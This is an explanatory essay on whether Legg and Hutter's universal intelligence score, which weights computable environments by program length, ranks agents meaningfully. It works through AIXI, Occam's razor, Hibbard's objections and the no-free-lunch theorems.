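# Does weighting environments by simplicity give a meaningful ranking of intelligence?

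## How the universal intelligence score ranks agents

The universal intelligence score defines intelligence mathematically for any system that can act and receive feedback, such as a person, an animal or a program. A system's score is the average reward it would collect over all environments a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting most. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published short accounts of the score in 2005 and 2006 and a full one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Systems can be ranked by their scores, and researchers have argued ever since about whether that ranking is meaningful.

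Legg and Hutter began with psychology, collecting informal definitions of intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) puts the number at about 70. They condensed these into the single definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

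### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter introduce their terms with a simple game. In each round of the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show before the coins settle. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. Everything else, including the coins and the payout, is the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (one dollar or zero).

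With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and zero or two heads come up a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, guessing 2 wins more often. A player who keeps a tally will notice the bias and switch, while a player who always guesses 1 will keep losing.

An agent, or policy (π), is a rule that maps the history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action. An environment (μ) is a computable process that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Rewards convey the goal, as treats do in training a dog, so the agent doesn't need language to receive instructions. The score depends only on how the agent acts, so a huge look-up table and an elegant algorithm that act alike get the same score.

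The value V of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. In an endless game that total could be infinite, which would make agents impossible to compare. The usual remedy is to discount, which means multiplying later rewards by a shrinking factor. But the choice of factor determines how far ahead planning is worthwhile, which is about 20 steps at a factor of 0.95. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition of intelligence to depend on such a choice, so they allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The Two Coins Game meets this condition if its prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, always guessing 1 then has a value of 1/2, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, returned to discounting and rescaled the result. Value lies between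 0 and 1 under either convention.

### Complexity and the weights

In the formal definition, the "wide range of environments" means every computable environment. Legg and Hutter considered including every environment that probability theory allows, but many of those have no finite description, and no computer could run them as a test. A computable environment can still be unpredictable. Coin tossing is included because a program can compute the odds, even though it cannot predict the tosses.

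The set is still infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. Equal positive weights, however small, would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would give every agent a score of zero. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, reasoning that an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations.

The universal intelligence score uses program length to measure how simple an environment is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, so it works much like a programming language. The reference machine (U) is the universal machine chosen for measuring program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on U. A string of a trillion zeros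 has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a string of a trillion random bits almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For an environment, K is in essence the length of the shortest program that describes how the environment behaves.

An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. The weights have a finite total because the programs are self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another and the machine can tell where each one ends. If coin tosses determine the machine's input, they produce a particular 20-bit program with probability 2 to the power −20. Any sequence of tosses can begin with at most one valid program, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

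The universal intelligence score of a policy is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward. V(π, μ) stands for the ability to achieve goals, the sum for the wide range of environments, and 2^(−K(μ)) for the preference for simplicity. The weights fall steeply. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and an environment of 30 bits about one billionth. An agent that falls short by 0.1 in one 10-bit environment needs an advantage of 0.1 in roughly a million 30-bit environments to make up the loss.

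Legg and Hutter (2006) give a second way to read the formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. One environment is drawn by lottery, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent plays in it without being told which one was drawn. This lottery is itself a single averaged environment, the universal mixture ξ, and the agent's score is its value in ξ. Leike and Hutter point out that no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because the lottery includes environments that always give full reward and others that always give none.

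Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs never finish, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. This is the halting problem. Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation and compared their definition with the standard definition of a random sequence as one that no program can compress. Nobody can verify that a sequence has that property either, but statisticians can still check it for many kinds of pattern.

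### The order of sample agents

Legg and Hutter did not have exact scores, so they argued for an ordering by reasoning about a handful of agents. One acts at random, and another is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A third, which they call "basic", keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. A fourth, "2back", does the same but bases its table on the last two actions, observations and rewards.

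The longer memory matters in a game that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The obvious solution is to alternate, which "basic" cannot represent. "2forward" maximises the sum of the next two estimated rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down on the next step and gets a larger reward. Climbing at every chance yields over five times as much in total as resting for ever, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

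AIXI, the last agent, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more credence. It updates those credences as it makes observations and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

| Claim by Legg and Hutter | Ground they give | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The random agent scores low | It exploits no regularity, so its value is "typically" low | Appeal to the typical case |
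| "Basic" beats the random agent | It has the higher value in "almost all" environments | Appeal to the typical case |
| "Basic" beats Deep Blue | Chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at trivial tasks elsewhere | Appeal to the typical case |
| "2back" beats "basic" | It can adapt to every regularity that "basic" can, and to more | One example, then "in general" |
| "2forward" beats "2back" | It plans further ahead and so tracks total reward more closely | One example, then "in general" |
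| No agent beats AIXI | AIXI maximises value in the universal mixture, which is the score | Proof |

Only the last line is a theorem, and it follows almost immediately from the definitions. The other claims are plausible, but doing better in almost all environments does not guarantee a higher score. Because the score weights environments by simplicity, a few with very short programs, in which the supposedly better agent does worse, could outweigh a vast number of complex ones in which it does better. Legg and Hutter do not show that such exceptions are absent or carry little weight. They also do not argue that Deep Blue outscores the random agent. Outside chess, Deep Blue is in effect an arbitrary fixed rule, which may do better or worse than chance.

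The claims about "2back" and "2forward" also don't account for the speed of learning. A larger table takes longer to fill. In both example games, the available reward halves at every step, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of the total is left. An agent that starts with an empty table has to find the pattern within its first few moves or gain almost nothing from it. The sum also includes games whose rewards shrink more slowly, which leave more time to learn, but nobody has calculated how the two kinds of game balance out for these agents.

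Legg and Veness approximated the universal intelligence score by generating random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and testing agents in the environments those programs defined. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. To deal with the halting problem, Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in one cycle, which left about 90 percent of the programs. Each program had a bit that could reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent acting at random averaged zero.

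Legg and Veness tested a random agent, Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The most advanced agent they tested was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 cycles the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent through Freq and the Q-learners to MC-AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer came first, because its richer model of the world took longer to learn, and early attempts to fix this failed. So an agent that can adapt to more environments will not necessarily score higher, and the argument from generality must also assume that the agent has enough time to learn. The experiment is still the best support for the informal ordering, although it used fixed-length runs without discounting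 and so tested a closely related measure rather than the score itself.

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score, but it is incomputable, so no program reaches that score. Leike and Hutter show that programs can come as close to it as one likes by storing AIXI's actions for enough initial steps in a table and taking any actions afterwards, when little reward remains. They also stress that AIXI has the top score only if the score and the agent use the same reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, still presents AIXI as the upper bound by definition and names incomputability as the main obstacle.

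There is little evidence of how the score ranks agents between the toy learners and AIXI. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They don't settle where humans would rank, but suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. In their companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they write more confidently that the score "correctly orders" simple agents, which is more than the arguments establish.

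### Three tests of a meaningful ranking

Any formula that scores agents also ranks them, but a meaningful ranking of intelligence should pass three tests. Under the separation test, agents that differ in ability should get different scores. Under the stability test, the order should stay the same when arbitrary technical choices change, such as the choice of reference machine. Under the merit test, the order should reflect ability on demanding tasks, not luck on easy ones.

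Legg and Hutter judged their proposal by their own list of criteria, four of which cover similar ground. They call a measure informative if it places every agent on a single scale, independently of how other agents perform. The separation test is stricter, because a measure that gave most agents nearly identical scores would still be informative in their sense.

Their criterion of being unbiased, which says a measure should not favour a particular culture or species, matches the stability test. They based their measure on computation to meet it. Under the same heading, they admit that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

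The merit test covers the remaining two criteria, validity and meaningfulness. A valid measure captures intelligence itself and not some related quantity, and Legg and Hutter argue that theirs is valid because it translates the informal definition. Genewein and colleagues grant that one could object that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Legg and Hutter use "meaningful" to mean that the score orders simple agents naturally and that a high score guarantees good performance in most simple and moderately complex environments. That guarantee concerns agents near the top, so it does not settle whether the higher-scoring of two middling agents is more capable. Samuel Alexander gave a reason for doubt in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet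 performance in the environments at or below 100 bits determines the score almost completely.

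## The argument from Occam's razor for weighting by simplicity

An infinite set of environments needs unequal weights, but the weights don't have to favour simple ones. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that intelligent agents follow the razor, so a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for following it. To do so, in their view, the test must weight environments by their complexity.

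### From good guesses to weights

An agent does not know which environment it is in, and many environments always fit its observations so far. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a typical IQ question, which asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. This polynomial is 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), a product that equals zero for each of the first four terms. Changing the 2 in front of the product can make the fifth term any number.

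Both 10 and 58 are consistent with the data, yet examiners mark 10 as correct. In Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which people continue a series of shapes, the right answer also continues the simplest pattern that explains the series. So IQ tests already reward people for applying Occam's razor, though the instructions usually don't mention it.

Following Occam's razor can still harm an agent. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No". Any sensible player is answering "Yes" every time by the 13th round, when the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "No" and survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, so they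 want the test to reward agents for following the razor on average, not in every case.

The weights are meant to achieve this. Suppose the game with the gun needs a program ten bits longer than the harmless game, to specify the fatal round. The harmless game then has 1,024 times the weight. An agent that refuses the 13th note loses a twentieth of the possible winnings in the harmless game, while an agent that accepts it in the other game loses at most all of them, so answering "Yes" is far better on average.

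### Complexity and difficulty

A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one, even though psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter describe an environment where actions and observations are related in intricate ways, but the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. The environment's program is long, and an agent would struggle to predict what it will observe next. But the environment is easy, because an agent that does nothing gets full reward. On this view, a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex.

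They conclude that environments must be weighted by their complexity, not their difficulty. In their account, a hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward. Occam's razor compares hypotheses by their own complexity, not by the complexity of the behaviour that would be best if they were true. A test that rewards use of the razor should therefore weight environments by their own complexity too.

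The example separates complexity from difficulty, but it also exposes a gap in the argument. The score depends only on rewards, and an environment that rewards every action equally gives the same reward to an agent with a perfect model as to an agent with none. Such environments add the same amount to every agent's score, whether or not the agent uses Occam's razor, so removing them all would not change the order of any two agents. The aim of rewarding agents for using the razor can therefore constrain the weights only of environments where a better model leads to better actions.

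### Programs as questions and as answers

Hibbard (2008) objected in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the argument confuses questions with answers. An agent that looks for a program to explain its observations should prefer a short one, because the program is its answer. In the universal intelligence score, however, programs are the questions. Hibbard argued that longer programs are harder questions, so they should arguably count for more.

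The environment that always gives reward shows that an environment with a long program can be easy. But a short program does limit how difficult an environment can be. Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that the complexity of an environment is roughly an upper bound on the complexity of an acceptable policy for it. An agent that contains the environment's program can use it to work out what to do, given enough computing time. Giving short programs heavy weight therefore favours environments with short solutions, and that part of Hibbard's objection stands.

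Legg and Hutter can reply that the examiner picks a program as the environment, and the agent tries to identify that same program. Whatever the examiner's weights, the agent with the best average score is one whose initial credences match them. If the weights departed far enough from the razor, an agent that trusted the razor would lose to one that did not, and the test would penalise good reasoning. This is a fair reply to Hibbard, but it applies to any weights. An examiner who favoured environments for some other property would reward agents for expecting that property. The case for simplicity therefore depends entirely on the first step, that following the razor is intelligent.

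Hibbard concedes that any weighting with a finite total over infinitely many environments must eventually favor simpler ones. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. He adds that random coin flips produce short programs more often than long ones, and that one may want to weight environments by their probability.

The concession doesn't restrict the weights over any finite range. An examiner could give every environment of up to 1,000 bits the same weight and start halving only after that, or give a 500-bit environment more weight than a 10-bit one. Hibbard's own alternative uses finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and sets lower and upper limits on that number. This leaves a finite number of environments, so he can let the weights increase with complexity.

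Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each bit because a bit has two possible states. A stronger reason is that the number of environments nearly doubles with each extra bit, so weights that shrank by a constant factor of less than two would add up to infinity. A factor of four would give a finite total but favour simple environments even more. Halving is therefore the slowest constant rate that keeps the total finite, though the argument from Occam's razor doesn't require the rate to be constant.

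### Whether simple environments have to dominate

An agent that follows the razor continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and not 58. To reward that answer, a test must follow those numbers with 10 more often than with 58, but most of its sequences don't have to be as simple as the even numbers.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already built a test of this kind. In their C-test, people continue series of letters. One item of complexity 9 is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. An item of complexity 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, because it interleaves one series running backwards through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter. The right answer to every item is the simplest continuation, which is much simpler than the alternatives. The examiner averages the results at each level of complexity and adds the averages, which can all have equal weight. So the C-test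 rewards the use of Occam's razor at every level without having to count easy items more than hard ones.

This doesn't settle the question for universal intelligence. The C-test covers a limited range of levels, and in a letter series the program that generates the series is both the task and the solution. In an interactive environment, the program that generates the environment can differ from the solution. For example, any behaviour succeeds in the environment that always gives reward.

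The distinction between likely continuations and dominant environments still holds. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that, in prediction, weighting by program length gives the more compressible continuation of the same history a higher probability. If the opening 2, 4, 6, 8, 58 takes 20 more bits to describe than 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, simplicity weighting makes the second opening about a million times likelier.

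Suppose instead that all environments of up to 1,000 bits have equal weight. The simpler opening leaves 20 more bits for describing what comes afterwards, so roughly a million times as many environments begin with it. The agent should still answer 10, by about the same margin. Yet nearly all the environments in this test have a complexity close to 1,000 bits, and the very simple ones contribute almost nothing to the total. An examiner can therefore reward agents for using Occam's razor without giving simple environments most of the weight.

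Even the halving rule does not determine the total weight of each level of complexity, as Hernández-Orallo shows by comparing ways of writing programs. If there is only one program of each length, the total for a level halves with every bit. Suppose instead that programs consist of four-bit characters, with one of the sixteen characters reserved to mark the end. Each additional character then multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16. If every program defines a different environment, the total falls by only a sixteenth per character. Legg and Hutter's argument is about the weight of one environment relative to another, and does not determine which of these patterns a test of intelligence should have.

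### Whether following the razor is intelligent

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the first step. They welcome judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but call the appeal to Occam's razor misguided. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, with particles forming galaxies and molecules forming animals. They also see no reason to choose a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that philosophers of science have not asked whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity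 leads to good decisions.

Some of these objections don't apply to the universal intelligence score. Program length gives simplicity an exact meaning once someone has chosen the reference machine. Legg and Hutter also don't require an agent to settle on one hypothesis. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, so a complex one can change what it does if enough is at stake.

Dominitz and Manski recognise that the score is a weighted average of this kind, and point out that decision theory has alternatives that need no weights. The maximin criterion judges a choice by its worst possible result. Minimax regret judges it by the largest possible gap between its result and the best one available. But neither can rank agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent has a worst result of 0. For any agent, there is also a long series of opening actions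 that it is very unlikely to perform, and some environment gives full reward for exactly that series and none otherwise. Every agent's maximum regret is therefore 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Both criteria need a narrower set of environments, and Dominitz and Manski regard intelligence as largely the ability to specify a realistic set.

Their main objection, that nobody has shown the world to be simple, needs a different answer. The best available is in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, where Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend a preference for short programs without assuming that the world is simple. They consider predictors that give a probability for each next bit of a sequence and incur a larger loss the less probability they gave to the bit that appears. If a predictor averages over many others, its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at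 most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the initial weight of that one. For example, if one of them has a 50-bit program and an initial weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the average will never lose more than 50 bits more than it does, however long the sequence. This holds for any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary.

The guarantee does not depend on simplicity, though. Sterkenburg derives the same bound for any positive weights, and doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why such predictors do well. Different weights only change which predictors the average can match with little extra loss. He also observes that one can read any predictor as favouring simplicity under some measure of description length. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a related complaint about machine learning, where the name of the razor can make "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good" look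 like a general principle.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any set of weights can count as a preference for simplicity, so they defend short programs as accessible instead. Somebody could plausibly find or write a short program with the information at hand, but not a program that contains next year's sports results. They prove that a predictor can do much better than their weighted average only if its own code holds extra information about the data. This is a good reason for an agent to start with short programs, but weaker support for an examiner's weights, because the proof concerns prediction, where a wrong guess does not affect what happens next, whereas a single wrong action in the banknote game ends the game.

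Accessibility also varies with the observer. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues account for this by measuring program length relative to the information an observer already has. If examiners did the same, those with different information would weight the same environments differently and could rank the same agents differently, so the ranking would fail the stability test.

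## No-free-lunch theorems and what a simplicity bias escapes

Despite the doubts about Occam's razor, weighting all environments equally is not a safe alternative. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem of a given kind. A measure of intelligence that treated all problems alike could therefore give every agent the same score. Supporters of simplicity weighting argue that it avoids this outcome without favouring any particular type of pattern.

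### Ties under equal weights

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for search in 1997. A search method looks for the highest output of an unknown function by probing one point after another. Suppose there are finitely many points and possible outputs, and the method never probes a point twice. Then no method does better than picking points at random when performance is averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) point out in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a method that moves towards higher outputs takes as long on average to find the maximum as one that moves towards lower outputs.

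For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. If a searcher probes one point and gets 1, four functions remain. Each of the other two points has the output 1 in exactly two of those four, so the probe gives the searcher no reason to prefer either point.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a counting version of the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction. A function assigns one of k outputs to each of n points, and a learner has seen its outputs at m of them. The unseen points can have any outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the output at one unseen point leaves n−m−1 points free, so each of the k possible outputs there occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, whatever the learner has seen.

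In their example, the inputs and outputs are both the numbers 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict the output at 0. Exactly 19^16 functions fit these observations, or about 288 quintillion. For each possible output at 0, exactly 19^15 of these functions, about 15 quintillion, give that output. Most people would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits, in arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock does after 12, and its output at 0 is 9.

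Statisticians guard against such rivals by choosing from a small family of functions, which makes an accidental fit less likely. Here there are 361 straight-line rules, compared with 130,321 rules for polynomials up to the third degree. But Ebtekar and colleagues observe that there are also 361 cubic rules beginning x³ − 4x², including the one that predicts 9. The size of the family therefore doesn't favour the straight line, and people who prefer it already did so before they saw the data.

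### Edmonds's objection and Hibbard's tie

Bruce Edmonds argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their score because they don't weight environments uniformly. They accepted that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, and said this would suggest their definition was too broad. But Leike and Hutter's look-up tables come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, so no such limit can be lower than that score.

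Hibbard proved that a measure of this kind can give every agent the same score when it weights environments equally. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a table that specifies the next state, an observation and a reward for every combination of state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards, so if the rewards are 0 and 1, all agents score 1/2.

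The proof compares machines that differ in a single reward. For example, two machines might be identical except that action A in state 7 earns 0 in one and 1 in the other. An agent cannot tell them apart until it takes that action in state 7, so it is equally likely to reach that point at any given step in both. Its reward there, averaged over the two machines, is 1/2. The same comparison works for every entry in the reward table, so the agent averages 1/2 throughout.

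This argument requires both equal weights and the ban on repeated states. If machines have only one state, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, there are four possible tables, and an agent that always takes action A averages 1/2 over them. Another agent tries A once, stays with it if the reward is 1 and otherwise switches to B for good. That agent averages 3/4 from the second step onwards. So agents can learn even under equal weights if the same situation can recur.

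Hibbard defends the ban by arguing that, under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never repeats a state exactly. He adds that people can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

His result also covers some weightings that favour simplicity. The proof requires equal weights only among machines with the same number of states, so an examiner could give the smallest machines nearly all the weight and every agent would still get the same score. Favouring small environments is therefore not enough to give agents different scores.

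### Weights that break the tie

Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds is incomplete for the same reason. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found that all search methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if any two functions with the same outputs in a different order have equal weight. With three points, the functions (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) must have the same weight, but (0,0,0) can have a hundred times as much. Everitt and colleagues use Igel and Toussaint's condition in their proofs.

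Simplicity weighting violates this condition once there are enough points. Everitt and colleagues consider functions that output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program describes the function however many points there are. But there are too few short programs to cover every position. With a million points, at least one position needs a program of 19 bits or more, and each doubling of the number of points adds a bit. Some of these functions must eventually differ in weight, so some search methods must do better than others. Everitt and colleagues prove that this also holds when performance is measured by the number of probes needed to find the maximum.

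The proof covers search. Universal intelligence has no equally general guarantee, because Leike and Hutter constructed a universal mixture under which all policies with a fixed finite lifetime get the same score. Whether simplicity weighting ranks agents differently therefore depends partly on the choice of reference machine.

### The size of the advantage

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, asked how much a simplicity bias helps in classification. A learner sees the labels of some items, each 0 or 1, and predicts the rest. If all possible labelings are weighted equally, every learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average. Lattimore and Hutter find equal weighting unreasonable because, even after a thousand years of blue skies, it would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

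They then weighted the possible labellings by simplicity and proved that some learner is wrong less than half the time. Their learner sees all but a fixed number of the labels. If it has seen only 1s, it predicts 1. Otherwise it predicts 0 for every remaining item or 1 for every remaining item, whichever has the lower average error, and that error is at most one half. The labelling with 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level as the number of items grows. The other labellings that fit training data of only 1s have at least one 0 among the remaining items. There is a fixed number of them, and each needs a program that specifies where its 0s are, so their total weight shrinks towards zero.

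Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it guarantees only some improvement on chance. They prove a much better bound for a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with the data. If the training items are a small random sample of a large set, the learner's error rate is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true labelling divided by the number of labels seen. For a labelling with a complexity of 1,000 bits and a sample of 100,000 labels, the bound is about 2 percent. The bound is useless for a random labelling, because its complexity is about as large as the number of items.

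The sample also has to be representative. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen items, from 0000 to 1111, whose labels are their first digits. A learner that sees only the first eight items sees only the label 0, so it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and get them all wrong. An agent in an interactive environment cannot count on a random sample, since what it sees depends on what it does.

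Search has this problem too, and the advantage there is more limited. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under simplicity weighting, the expected number of probes needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points for every method, computable or not. This is because needle-in-a-haystack functions, which have a single 1, are both simple and difficult. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the needle's position, so each of these functions has a weight of roughly one millionth times a constant. There are a million of them, so together they have a fixed share of the total weight, however large the search space. A probe that misses the needle rules out only that point. If all positions are equally likely, any method has to probe about half of the points on average.

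Computable methods face a further obstacle, because a short program can simulate the method, try it on every function and output the one on which it does worst. That function's complexity is at most the length of the method's program plus a constant, so its weight does not shrink to zero as the search space grows. For a method with a 100-bit program, the resulting lower bound on search time is only about 2^−100 of the number of points, and Everitt and colleagues consider it mainly of theoretical interest.

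Everitt and colleagues also stress that two methods may still need to search very different fractions of the space. Their bounds limit how well any method can cope with ever larger spaces, but not how much two methods can differ in performance on a space of a given size. A ranking only needs that difference to be large enough. The needle functions are a bigger concern for universal intelligence, because some simple environments resemble them. For example, a lock that gives a reward only for the right password has a short program if the password is short, yet an agent learns almost nothing from wrong guesses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that complexity alone does not measure how difficult a function is to optimise.

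A simplicity bias also makes a learner worse at predicting some functions, though this can be hard to notice. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, consider functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. There are 128 strings and so 2^128 functions. Averaged over all of them, any learner gets half of the unseen outputs wrong. Yet a deep neural network does better than chance on the simpler functions, and so does a learner restricted to simple hypotheses. By the no-free-lunch theorem, below-chance performance on other functions must cancel these gains exactly. But nearly all of the 2^128 functions are complex, so the average shortfall on each is tiny.

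### Why past success cannot justify the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument rules out justifying a simplicity bias by its past success. Suppose that a learner faces a series of problems and has seen the complete solution to each one so far. The next solution could be any of the k^n functions, and each comes next in an equal share of the ways the series could continue. With 19 points and 19 outputs, there are 19^19 functions, or about 2 × 10^24. Even if f(x) = x had solved the first thousand problems, it would be the next solution no more often than any other function. Learning which bias works is itself a learning problem, and it too requires a bias.

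Evolution does not remove the difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the functions from a set of 19 numbers to itself, with all functions equally common. Each day, the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly, but only one in 19 will pass a fourth test on a new number. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution could do better because the population was uneven before selection began, with molecules forming simple computing mechanisms more often than complex ones.

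Ebtekar and colleagues apply the result to a 2024 argument by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who held that learning succeeds because real data and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the observation, but reply that any argument from empirical success leads back to the question of why past success should continue.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) extends the problem to ordinary scientific practice by comparing two scientists. One uses cross-validation, testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the method with the fewest errors. The other keeps the method with the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert does not expect anyone to copy the second scientist. He observes that researchers often debate a preference for low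 complexity, while nobody debates the assumption behind cross-validation, even though it is very hard to express mathematically. Good results on held-back data would therefore support a simplicity bias only by relying on another assumption, although a more widely accepted one.

### Different scores and the right order

Breaking a tie does not show that the resulting order is correct. Suppose the only candidates in the 19-point example are f(x) = x, with weight 3/4, and the cubic function, with weight 1/4. An agent that predicts 0 scores 3/4, and an agent that predicts 9 scores 1/4. Swapping the weights reverses the order. Both weightings break the tie, so the need to break it is no reason to prefer either order.

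Wolpert calculates a search method's expected performance by multiplying its result on each problem by the probability of that problem and adding up the products. The universal intelligence score has the same form, with weights in place of probabilities. An agent scores highly if it does well where the weights are large, so the ranking can be no better justified than the weights. Wolpert also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for probability distributions, which shows that if one method does better than another across some set of distributions, it does correspondingly worse across all the others. In his view, work that claims to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length, only assumes a particular distribution.

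Supporters of the bias consider it an assumption, but a mild one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the uniform assumption "misguided" because it would make general learning futile, and experience suggests otherwise. They argue that simplicity weighting assumes the world has some structure without specifying which kind. Lattimore and Hutter add that almost all functions are random, and that predicting them is no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. On this view, a test would lose little by ignoring them.

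Everitt and colleagues defend the simplicity bias differently. If an unknown program generated the function, treating all programs as equally likely is arguably more natural than treating all functions that way. This amounts to weighting functions by simplicity, because random bits form short programs more often than long ones.

These are good reasons to reject uniform weights, but weaker reasons to adopt the weights in the universal intelligence score. Impartiality does not settle which weights to choose, because treating all functions alike leads to ties between agents, while treating all programs alike leads to simplicity weighting. The counting argument about past success also applies to the appeal to experience. An examiner can reward agents for finding structure without letting the simplest environments dominate the score, as the earlier 1,000-bit example showed.

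Sterkenburg denies that any such assumption is universal. Every prior, including one over computable processes, suits some circumstances and fails in others. Treating the computable one as universal requires holding that nature produces only computable processes, a position he finds hard to evaluate.

He also describes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument. For any computable predictor, someone can compute a sequence that it never learns, by checking its prediction at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Any agent people could build has a narrower bias than the universal mixture, and the universal intelligence score ranks such agents by a standard none of them can fully meet.

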